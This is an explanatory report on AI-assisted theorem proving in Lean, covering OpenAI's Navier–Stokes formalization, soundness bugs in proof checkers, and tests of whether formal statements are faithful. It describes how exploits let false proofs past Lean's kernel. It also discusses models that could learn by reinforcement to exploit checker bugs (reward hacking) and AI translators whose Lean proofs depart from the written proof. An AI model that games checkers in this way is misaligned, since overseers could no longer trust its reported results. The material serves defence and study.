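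The Hodge conjecture, which concerns smooth shapes defined by polynomial equations in complex projective space, needs even more. Topology assigns certain classes to such a shape, and the classes that come from smaller algebraic shapes inside it always have a special form. The conjecture says that every class of this form is a combination, with rational coefficients, of classes that come from algebraic shapes. Stating it requires the "cycle class map", which takes an algebraic shape to its class and which Mathlib lacks. Somebody has proposed a formal statement for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean. When Buzzard wrote about it, the statement relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

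The proof of the classification is at least some evidence for its definitions, but the Hodge conjecture has no proof to support its definitions. A mistake in them could also make the conjecture easier to prove or refute. It would be trivially true if the code accidentally counted every class as algebraic, and easy to refute if the code sent every algebraic shape to zero. Either result would pass the kernel and might make headlines. Experts would do best to review the 10,000 lines before an AI system attempts the problem, as they did with the two lines for the Riemann hypothesis, so that nobody is tempted to judge the definitions by whether they led to a result.

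A formal statement published in advance still needs review. In a January 2026 discussion on the Lean community's online chat (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), Tomas Skrivan looked at a public formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, from a repository he remembered as mostly AI-generated. He thought the statement was wrong, partly because it gave a solution a time T that was a real number and therefore finite, whereas the problem asks for solutions that last forever. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of all seven prize problems, now includes tests that compile along with the statements. Some confirm that a definition agrees with Mathlib's. Others show why a particular formulation is defective, and should stop compiling once somebody fixes the formulation.

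### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a viscous fluid moves. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, by proving one of four statements. In statements A and B, a smooth solution always exists for all time if there is no external force, either in unbounded space (A) or in a periodic box (B). In statements C and D, no such solution exists for some smooth starting state and some smooth external force, either in unbounded space (C) or in a periodic box (D).

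OpenAI proved C and D. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* considers the equations

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,  ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the external force. The main theorem says that for every ν > 0 there is a smooth force, zero outside a bounded region of space and time, with the following effect. The fluid starts at rest and moves smoothly until time 1. As time 1 approaches, its greatest speed grows without limit, although its total kinetic energy stays bounded. It follows that no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time with the same force and the same start.

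The result therefore depends on forcing and leaves A and B undecided. OpenAI's companion theorem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, uses no force. A formal statement has to specify whether there is a force and what conditions it meets, while a headline such as "fluids can blow up" does not distinguish the two results.

The theorem is hard mainly because the force f must stay smooth. Any flow satisfies the equation if f is defined as the result of computing the left-hand side. If f could become infinite, it would therefore be easy to write down a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit. In OpenAI's construction, the separate terms on the left grow without bound but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth through time 1. A formal statement that didn't require f to be smooth at time 1 would be another theorem that is too easy, so a reader should check that condition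 first.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. The public model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* takes this as a sign of how the company rates its result against the prize's criteria, and sees the forcing as the main issue. That inference is weak, because OpenAI gave no reason and the official problem statement includes alternatives C and D, which both allow forcing.

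OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean code, describes the formal results as C and D themselves: smooth starting data and forcing exist for which no suitable solution lasts for all time. The theorem in the paper adds details, such as that the fluid starts from rest and its speed becomes unbounded. These details don't matter for the prize problem, but anyone who wanted to build on them would have to check whether a Lean theorem states them.

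### Lemmas that differ between the paper and the code

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the Navier–Stokes theorem to be correct. They argue that it does not show the paper's proof to be correct, because some of the paper's steps do not appear in the code. They do not say that the paper's proof is wrong.

One of their examples is Lemma 8.6, which concerns undoing a derivative. Let F be a smooth periodic function of two variables whose average is zero, and let N be differentiation in a fixed direction. The lemma derives bounds on the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m from bounds on the derivatives of F up to a higher order. That order is m + 4 in the paper and m + 5 in the closest theorem in the code, so the code's theorem assumes more and is weaker.

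The difference comes from how each proof adds up a Fourier series, which writes F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. Each derivative that F has makes the size of its waves fall off faster by one power of |k|. Undoing N removes one of these powers, and taking m derivatives of the result removes m more. If F has m + 4 derivatives, the resulting terms shrink like 1/|k|³. Their sum is finite because in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. The Lean proof relies on a general-purpose lemma that produces terms shrinking like 1/|k|⁴, so it uses one more derivative than necessary.

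The other example is a bound on a pressure term. OpenAI's argument uses this bound to show that two solutions with the same force and the same starting conditions must be identical. The code proves a different bound in a different way. The paper's bound uses only B, which measures the size of the difference between the two velocities in a region. The code's bound also uses A, which measures how steeply that difference varies.

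| | In the paper | In the Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of F needed to bound m derivatives of N⁻¹F | m + 4 | m + 5 |
| Quantities in the pressure bound | B | A and B |
| When the pressure bound holds | At almost every time | At every time |
| Main tool for the pressure bound | A theorem cited from the literature | An easier case of that theorem, with a Sobolev inequality |

The code is not always weaker, since its pressure bound holds at every time. It may also take a different route for a practical reason. A paper can cite a theorem from a book, but a Lean proof can use a theorem only if it is in the library or someone proves it first, so a longer route through easier facts can be less work.

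This mismatch does not affect the main theorem. The functions in Lemma 8.6 have derivatives of every order, so the proof can use an extra one, and Lean checked that every later step works with the weaker lemma. But a mathematician who cites the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in other work is relying on the written proof, which Lean did not check.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the system's procedure. The system receives a correct formal statement and a written proof, and it revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. This procedure doesn't reward staying close to the written proof, and if the written proof contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Mismatches also occur with simple problems. Given a correct proof that tr(A²) ≥ 0 for a real symmetric matrix A, a chatbot left out the main step, a change to a basis in which A is diagonal, and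 instead summed the squares of the matrix entries.

OpenAI describes its repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" the papers. That is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes every numbered lemma. Bastounis and colleagues say that finding the differences by hand was slow and delicate. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to a particular lemma and asked for discrepancies, it reported them in about three minutes. An author could run this comparison routinely before publishing, although a report of no differences would be weaker evidence than a reported difference that a reader can confirm. Bastounis and colleagues expect similar mismatches in the Euler proof, but they have not examined it in detail.

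Differences of this kind become outright failures when the aim is to translate a whole text. The Meta group that announced Lean versions of 26 textbooks in May 2026 reported 45,000 checked declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the files. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which the group claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the system had proved exactly those parts of an algebraic geometry book that Mathlib already contained, and had failed on everything else. The group relied mostly on other AI models to check whether its translations were faithful. These reports cover two of the 26 books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole library, but they do show that the number of accepted declarations is a poor measure of how much of a book was translated.

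### The argument from the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue, in five steps, that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They compare the task with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs and inputs.

1. An AI system is a computer program, so the limits on what programs can compute apply to it.
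2. A trustworthy translator must always answer. For every text, it must give either a faithful translation or the verdict that the text cannot be translated.
3. Some texts refer to a number that may not exist. Imagine a textbook that lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. It picks the polynomial with number e in this list and defines n_e as the least n for which no natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ make the polynomial zero. It then sets r = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If n_e exists, the remark is true and easy to translate. If every n has a solution, then n_e and r do not exist, and a translation that Lean accepts cannot be faithful.
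4. The translator must therefore decide, for every e, whether n_e exists.
5. No program can decide this when k is at least 9, not even one that could call on a magical device for solving the halting problem.

The last step uses a theorem from work on Hilbert's tenth problem. For any program, one can write down a polynomial with at most nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. Asking whether the polynomial has no solution for some n is therefore the same as asking whether the program runs forever on some input. With the magical device, one could test inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the search would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one. If the program stops on every input, the search goes on forever without giving an answer.

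Adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of n_e produces harder and harder versions of the question. Bastounis and colleagues measure difficulty by how many successive limits a computation needs. The halting problem needs one limit. If you run the program for longer and longer, guessing "never stops" until it stops, your guesses eventually settle on the right answer. The question about n_e needs two limits, and the harder versions need three, four and so on without end. This is what they mean by saying informally that faithful translation "is harder than any computational problem".

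The AI system could keep trying until Lean accepts a translation, but Bastounis and colleagues show that Lean can accept one even when n_e does not exist. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so n_e does not exist. But Mathlib's sInf function returns the least member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses sInf sets n_e to 0 and r to 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

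The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on requiring the translator to always answer. The theorem does not apply to a translator that may reply "I don't know". One that always gave this reply would never mistranslate anything, so the practical question is how often a useful translator would have to abstain, which the theorem does not quantify. Bastounis and colleagues write that a translator will have to admit in many cases that it does not know.

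The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing that any given program must fail on some polynomial in the list, but not that it fails on texts that mathematicians write. Mathematicians who define a number as the least one with some property normally prove first that such a number exists. Finding proofs faces a similar barrier, since no program can decide for every formal statement whether it has a proof, yet Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Human translators would not do better on the difficult polynomials either, unless people can solve problems that no program can. For an overseer, the 38 theorems whose code states something else are more informative than the theorem about n_e, because they come from papers that people might rely on.

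Even in the example with n_e, a translator does not have to know whether the number exists. Lean's libraries also have a function called Nat.find, which returns the least number with a given property but requires as input a proof that such a number exists. A system that used Nat.find and kept trying until Lean accepted its work might search forever, but it would never produce the false translation, because the required proof does not exist for x₁ + x₂ − n. With Nat.find, the kernel checks the assumption that was otherwise hidden. Lean accepts code written with either function, however, so somebody still has to read the definition to see which one the translator chose.

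## Faults in the proof checker

Where OpenAI's code fell short of its papers, the fault was in the formal statements, and Lean's kernel had worked correctly. In July 2026 the kernel itself failed. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has never found an exception. Kumar's code had no missing steps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately.

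On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan cut the code down to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from "False", so the same trick would have "proved" the Riemann hypothesis, or its negation. The Lean developers had a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, according to de Moura's postmortem of 1 August. Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and a patched version of Lean came out the same day.

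### How one proof passed two checkers

Lean's kernel had a fault in how it checked "nested" data types, whose definitions use the new type inside another type. For example, a user might define a family tree as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. The kernel translates a nested definition into a simpler one before checking it. The translation dropped any parameter that the data did not use, and the kernel never properly checked the expression the user had written for that parameter. A user could put a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction from it.

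Nanoda did check that position, but an unrelated bug in how it handled reading a component out of a data structure let the expression in Kumar's proof through. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report, so anyone running the newest version was safe. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner hypothesizes that strong models able to find such bugs had just become available.

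Nobody would have triggered the kernel bug by accident, because the part of Lean that processes ordinary source code rejects the faulty expression. To trigger it, an author has to write a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested forbidding such programs, but de Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from. Comparator did not protect against the bug if it used only the official kernel, and Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 warned users about this.

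### The bug hunts of August

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. Six days before Gopinathan's report, the developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such code already had more direct ways to cheat.

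After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and the developers fixed six more mistakes. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0 classify three of these as soundness bugs, which could let the kernel accept a false theorem, and a fourth as a possible soundness bug. Only one of them would have got past comparator.

De Moura published a second postmortem, on the continuing hunt, on 24 August. By mid-September the developers had closed three more routes to a proof of False, which Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.34.0 describe them. In one, the kernel stored earlier results in a way that made new results depend on what it had already processed. In another, a test returned "no" when it should have rejected the input, so the kernel skipped a safeguard. Nanoda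 also accepted that false proof. The third was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The runtime counts how many places use each piece of data, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make this counter overflow and corrupt the kernel's data.

| Release with the fix | Fault | Found by | What rejects the false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
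| 22 July | Missing check on variables | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The official kernel in a separate process |
| 28 July | Unchecked parameter (the Collatz case) | Kumar and Gopinathan | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 10 August | Six further mistakes, not all of them dangerous | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | Nanoda |
| 14 September | Answers that depended on earlier questions | Selsam, with OpenAI models | Nanoda |
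| 14 September | "No" instead of a rejection | Selsam, with OpenAI models | Probably lean4lean |
| 14 September | Overflowing counter in the runtime | Selsam, with OpenAI models | Any kernel not built on Lean's runtime |

Such bugs had been rare. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on the checker of that name, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its entire release history. Breitner attributes the sudden spike to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs, and mentions that people also found bugs in other proof assistants. The known exploits all needed deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt older theorems by people who were trying to write correct proofs. But they matter a lot to someone who receives a proof from a system they don't trust.

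### How much a second checker helps

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand. If a second checker is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, both accept only one false proof in a million, and three such checkers all accept only one in a billion. In general, n independent checkers with error rate p all accept a false proof with probability pⁿ.

Two teams can make the same mistake, however, especially if one of them worked from the other's code. If a share s of each checker's errors is common to all of them, the chance that all n fail is roughly

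s·p + ((1 − s)·p)ⁿ.

With s = 10% and p = 1/1,000, two checkers fail together about once in 10,000 false proofs, a hundred times as often as independent checkers would. Adding a third checker with the same shared errors hardly lowers this rate, because the term s·p doesn't depend on n. Selsam's searches suggest that 10% is plausible, since nanoda shared one of the nine faults, though nine is a small sample and two of the faults were apparently harmless.

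Some of Lean's checkers share designs. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because the relevant part was ported from the official kernel. When Breitner first tried to build a safer checker, he started from a copy of nanoda. The Kernel Arena, a public website that tests Lean checkers against each other, listed 36 of them by December, but they are not all independent. The arena's page on one of them, *Checker "kiota"*, describes it as written from scratch and "Not a nanoda fork". The six kernels that comparator can run include two builds of the official kernel, two versions of con-leche, and lean4lean, which closely follows the official kernel. Because of this overlap, the six amount to only about three independent checkers for catching design errors.

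The formula also treats a false proof as an accident. Someone looking for a proof that will pass can find a different bug in each checker and use both in the same proof, as in the Collatz case. The checkers only need to have a bug each at the same time, even if they don't share one. If each of two checkers has an exploitable bug on one day in ten, and the bugs are independent, both are vulnerable on one day in a hundred. That is much worse than one in a million, and it depends on how quickly people install fixes. The Lean developers responded by running nanoda by default on the public comparator website and updating it daily.

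### Paulson's spare car

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks the whole approach has taken more effort than its results justify. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post written two days after the Collatz fix, Paulson (2026) compares storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either when the car breaks down. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through.

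Paulson also complains that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and its relatives start from a few basic principles and derive things like recursive functions and tree-shaped data from them. This work is tedious but happens outside the kernel, so a mistake there cannot produce a contradiction. Lean builds such features into the kernel, and the Collatz bug was in one of them. For maximum soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with very small kernels, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He does not claim that Isabelle is free of bugs.

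De Moura, by contrast, concluded from the same incident that independent checking still works, provided that users keep both programs current. The false proof needed a different bug in each program to get through. He also defends stored proofs because a kernel can check them in a separate process from the code that built them, which is valuable when the author may be hostile. If a system has discarded its proofs, a sceptic has to run the author's code again.

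The later bug hunts mostly support de Moura. Nanoda rejected false proofs that the official kernel accepted, which is what a second checker is for. But researchers found those bugs by deliberately attacking the official kernel. In none of these cases did nanoda expose a false theorem already in circulation, so Paulson's observation may still be literally true. He is also right about the resources external checking requires. De Moura writes in his account of the new kernels that the current way of using external checkers does not scale to the largest projects. One repository already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion.

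Lean's developers have moved some way towards Paulson's view on the size of the kernel. Breitner wrote a tool that rebuilds any of Lean's inductive types, including nested ones, from five basic types and proves that the rebuilt version obeys the right rules. This is the kind of derivation Paulson wants. Arthur Adjedj is revising Lean's logic and working on simpler kernels, whose specifications would also be easier for people to validate.

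### A checker with its own proof

From version 4.35.0, Lean has a command that rechecks a finished project in a sandbox. It exports the proofs to a file and checks them with a version of the official kernel that runs without its usual surrounding software. In a stricter "paranoid" mode, the command also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a build of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, since corrupted memory could silently lead to a wrong answer.

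More checkers make a shared bug less likely, but they can't rule one out. Breitner wanted a checker whose acceptance of a proof would be conclusive. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would use set theory to justify every step. Each Lean expression would stand for a set. Whenever the checker treated two expressions as equal, it would have to prove that they stood for the same set, and whenever it assigned an expression to a type, that one set was a member of the other. After a few weeks this worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use because it required a lot of bookkeeping and extra checks that served only to complete the justifications.

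Con-leche, his later attempt with Claude, avoids this drawback by proving the checker correct once. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, in which every accepted theorem is true. "False" is not true in any model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. The proof covers the program itself, so it rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz case. It does not slow the checker down. Con-leche executes about 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel on Mathlib, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

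One remaining assumption is that set theory is consistent. *Lean4Lean* cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals". These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. To reassure mathematicians, Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who translated set theory into a type theory of this kind, and a version of the type theory back into set theory with such cardinals. An inconsistency in set theory would also undermine much of ordinary mathematics, so few users will worry about this assumption.

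Relying on the proof about con-leche is also circular, because Lean's official kernel checked it. A bug in that kernel could in principle have made it accept a faulty proof. But the known bugs need specially built input, and other kernels can check the same proof. The arena uses con-leche as one of its test projects, and kiota accepted it in under three minutes. A person still has to judge whether the theorem states what a checker should guarantee.

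Con-leche's proof doesn't cover the compiler or runtime that con-leche relies on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved with the verification tool Aeneas that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs rely on different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to have the same bug. Con-ron adds little protection against a mistake in the theorem about con-leche, because it uses the same algorithm. Neither program can detect a faulty processor or a tampered machine.

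### Faults beneath verified code

Marc Ilunga of the security company Trail of Bits found a fault in Lean's runtime while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes the fault, which affected a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a position extremely far beyond the end, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. A proof that uses both results can conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from there prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

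The kernel was not at fault. Lean has an option that lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code, which requires trusting the compiler as well. Lean records the use of this option as an additional axiom. It listed that axiom for the false Fermat proof along with the three standard ones, so comparator would normally have rejected the proof. The developers fixed the memory problem about three hours after the report and the mismatch with the definition within five days.

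A similar fault affects programs with correctness proofs. In early 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any data under one gigabyte. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan (kirancodes) had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. Gopinathan first removed all the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran the program about 105.8 million times on altered input files over some 19 hours.

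It found no memory faults in the verified code but two problems outside it. One was in the Lean runtime. If a program requested an extremely large amount of memory, the size calculation wrapped around to a small number, and the program could then write past the end of the space it was given. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The other was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. This code used the content size stated in a file without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make the program run out of memory and crash.

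Neither problem contradicts the theorem, which covers only files that lean-zip has compressed itself, not archives that a stranger has tampered with. The result is good evidence that proofs remove errors from the code they cover. It also shows why an overseer should ask which parts of a program the theorem covers before relying on the word "verified". Lean 4.34.0 closed a similar gap by blocking builds that use old versions of an outside library for large numbers, because bugs in those versions could make Lean produce unsound results.

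### Whether models exploit faults unprompted

AI models can find and exploit faults in proof checkers when people ask them to. One of OpenAI's agents produced two different exploits from a single bug report. It is less clear whether a model would do this unprompted when asked for an honest proof.

A model could plausibly learn to exploit bugs in a proof checker during training. Developers train theorem-proving models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model each time the checker accepts a proof, even if the proof passes only because of a bug. Suppose one attempt in a million hits such a bug. In a training run of a million attempts, the chance of at least one hit is about 63%, and the reward then makes similar attempts more common. In slides for a March 2026 talk, de Moura quotes Terence Tao's warning that proof assistants must have no backdoors because "reinforcement learning is just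 so good at finding these backdoors".

Breitner, writing in December, called the concern theoretical. He had seen publicity stunts in which someone made an agent look sneaky, but he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. His judgment carries weight because he works on Lean's kernels and followed the bug reports closely. But he would not normally see what happens inside a company's training runs, where the pressure to find a shortcut is greatest. The known bugs would be hard to hit by chance, since most require a program that bypasses Lean's normal input.

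A developer who trains models against a checker can look for such behaviour by running accepted proofs through a second kernel of a different design. A valid proof should pass both unless it uses a feature that one of them doesn't support. De Moura asks people to contact the Lean developers if one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it. In a training run, such a result would also be a reason to stop rewarding that proof and find out how the model came to write it.

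## Experiments on checking the translation into logic

Translation errors are harder to catch than faults in a proof checker. Two kernels can check each other because both apply the same precise rules, but no precise rules determine what an English sentence means. Researchers have therefore counted unfaithful translations by hand and tested several ways of detecting them automatically.

### How often people get the statement wrong

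A benchmark for theorem-proving models is a collection of formal statements, usually paired with the original problems in English. Audits of these collections show how often people write or approve a formal statement that does not match the original problem.

One of the most widely used benchmarks is miniF2F, with 488 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found mismatches between the English and the formal version in more than half of them and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Many formal versions were easier than the original. Some contained the answer that contestants had to find, and others covered only non-negative numbers where the problem concerned all real numbers. Sixteen problems could not be proved.

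ProofNet consists of 371 university-level exercises. For *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues read the statements three times, searched for counterexamples, and ran a prover to see whether its proofs exploited flaws that readers had missed. They found mistakes in 118 entries (32%). *Ground False* (An, Min and colleagues, 2026) later audited 367 entries and found 204 unfaithful (56%), 104 of them mathematically false. The same procedure gave rates from 4.8% to 60.0% in six other benchmarks. The auditors attributed the spread mainly to how carefully each benchmark's creators had worked. But the two ProofNet counts show that a rate also depends on how strict and thorough the auditors are.

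The most careful collection is probably AnnalsChallenge. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing 50 statements by hand, each the main result of a recent paper in a leading journal. The team, which included Buzzard, reviewed every statement and then ran three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements (22%), which the team corrected before release. In seven other cases, the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false without it. For example, one theorem about polynomials allowed zero variables, a case in which it is false, so a faithful translation would have been unprovable.

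Models have improved a lot since 2022, when Codex translated a quarter of its competition problems perfectly. In the audit by Ospanov and colleagues, human judges accepted 88% of the first attempts by Kimina, a specialized translator, on half of miniF2F. Kimina isn't necessarily better than Browning's team, whose statements came from research papers and faced a stricter review, but human authors clearly write unfaithful statements too.

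Some errors can be found without judging what a statement means. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, wrote programs that look for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and hazards such as subtraction that stops at zero. They ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems counting copies separately. The programs issued 4,833 warnings and proved a defect in 398 cases, half of which were stray axioms in a single benchmark. In the original ProofNet they proved 5 defects, far fewer than the 104 false statements that *Ground False* counted there. Such programs cannot refute an unfaithful statement if it is true and its assumptions are consistent.

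A surprisingly easy proof sometimes reveals an error in the translation into logic. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case of problem 124 in a collection of questions by Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof.

### Translating a rule there and back

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a method that needs no correct translation to compare with. It has four steps:

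1. A model translates a rule into a formal statement.
2. The model, in a fresh call that does not include the rule, turns the formal statement back into English.
3. Another fresh call translates this new English into logic again.
4. An SMT solver looks for a situation in which one of the two formal statements holds and the other does not. If there is none, they are equivalent and the rule passes.

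Take an invented rule: "A person riding a bicycle at night must use a front light, unless the street is lit." Let N mean that the person is riding at night, L that the street is lit and F that the front light is on. The round trip could go in any of these ways:

| Formal statement | Back in English | Translated again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| If N and not L, then F | At night, a cyclist on an unlit street must use a front light. | If N and not L, then F | Passes, correctly |
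| If N and not L, then F | At night, a cyclist on a lit street may ride without a front light. | If N and L, then not F | Fails, although the original translation was right |
| If N, then F | A cyclist must use a front light at night. | If N, then F | Passes, although the exception is missing |

In the failed run, the solver can return the case of a cyclist who rides along a lit street at night with the light on, which the original formal statement allows and the later one forbids. In the last run, the model lost the exception at the start, and the later steps could not restore it because they never use the original rule. The two formal statements agree, but both would penalize people for riding on a lit street without a light.

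The real experiment used 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators. Every call included a fixed vocabulary of nearly 200 logical terms for things like a vehicle's speed at a given time. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed on the first attempt. When a rule failed, a model identified the earliest faulty step and repaired it, and the later steps ran again, up to three times. This raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%.

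The pass rate can rise without the translations improving. If the fault lies in a later step, as with the failed cyclist rule, the repair changes only the test and not the original formal statement. On the traffic rules, Claude attributed the failure to the last translation in 55% of its diagnoses.

Amrollahi and colleagues tested in two ways whether passing predicts faithfulness. First, a small language model compared each rule with its back-translation. After repairs, it rated the pair as unrelated or contradictory 1.45 to 2.52 times as often for rules that failed as for rules that passed, but this model is unreliable on legal text. Second, one of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's translations without knowing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, compared with 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong. A split at least this favourable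 to the method would occur by chance about one time in five, so this result only weakly supports it. The human check also suggests that most failures are false alarms.

For 26 rules, at least one of the models never reached agreement under any repair method. Typical causes were terms missing from the vocabulary, nested "and" and "or" conditions, exceptions, and limits that depended on something else. The method also treats each rule in isolation, so if another section of the code redefines "vehicle", both translations will miss this in the same way and the rule can still pass.

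### Testing a theorem by its consequences

Equivalence is a useful test for traffic rules because logic alone doesn't imply them, but it works badly for theorems. Once Lean can prove two theorems, it can also prove that each implies the other, even if one is Fermat's Last Theorem and the other is 1 + 1 = 2. So two true translations of the same sentence are always equivalent, however different their meanings.

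Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the theorem that every continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum to illustrate the problem. A faithful formal statement is that if K is non-empty, it contains a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. Without the non-empty condition, the statement is false, because the empty set contains no points. If a translator swaps the quantifiers, the statement becomes that for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivially true, because x can be y itself, and Lean will accept a one-line proof.

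Their method tests what follows from a candidate formal statement:

1. A program makes deliberately wrong copies of the English sentence, for example by dropping an assumption or swapping two quantifiers.
2. A model writes short statements, called probes, that should follow from the original but not from a wrong copy, or the reverse.
3. A model translates the probes into Lean.
4. Lean's automatic proof tools get 30 seconds per probe to determine whether it follows from the candidate.
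5. The candidate gets a score for how well the answers match the predictions. A high score means acceptance, a low one rejection, and a middling one review by a person.

On a benchmark of just over 2,100 pairs of sentences and Lean statements, the probes detected 89.6% of the unfaithful pairs while wrongly flagging 3% of the faithful ones. At the same rate of false alarms, a language model that judged the pairs directly detected 63.3%, and a comparison based on back-translation detected 58.9%. A leading translator got 19.4% of statements wrong in the paper's tests. If the probes performed as well on its output, about 2.5% of the statements they accepted would still be unfaithful.

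The detection rates are probably optimistic, because the benchmark's errors came from fixed rules for altering statements, and similar rules produce the wrong copies that guide the probes. The method may do less well on unanticipated mistakes. Another test used 384 model translations that two experts had labelled. The probes agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.77 and 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), while language-model judges reached 0.58.

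Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of a faithful statement is also a problem. They define it as one that is provably equivalent to what competent mathematicians would accept, so the swapped version of the maximum theorem counts as faithful, since Lean can prove both versions. A perfect prover would answer every probe the same way for all true candidates. The method can tell true statements apart only because the proof tools give up after 30 seconds. The paper recommends stronger tools to reduce false alarms, but they could make it harder to detect statements that are true but too easy.

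The probes also missed an error that the paper treats as a difference in convention. The original statement was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if a structure-preserving map sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same element. The formal version replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, and this made the statement false. For example, the map that takes a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A separate comparison of the types in the statement did flag the change.

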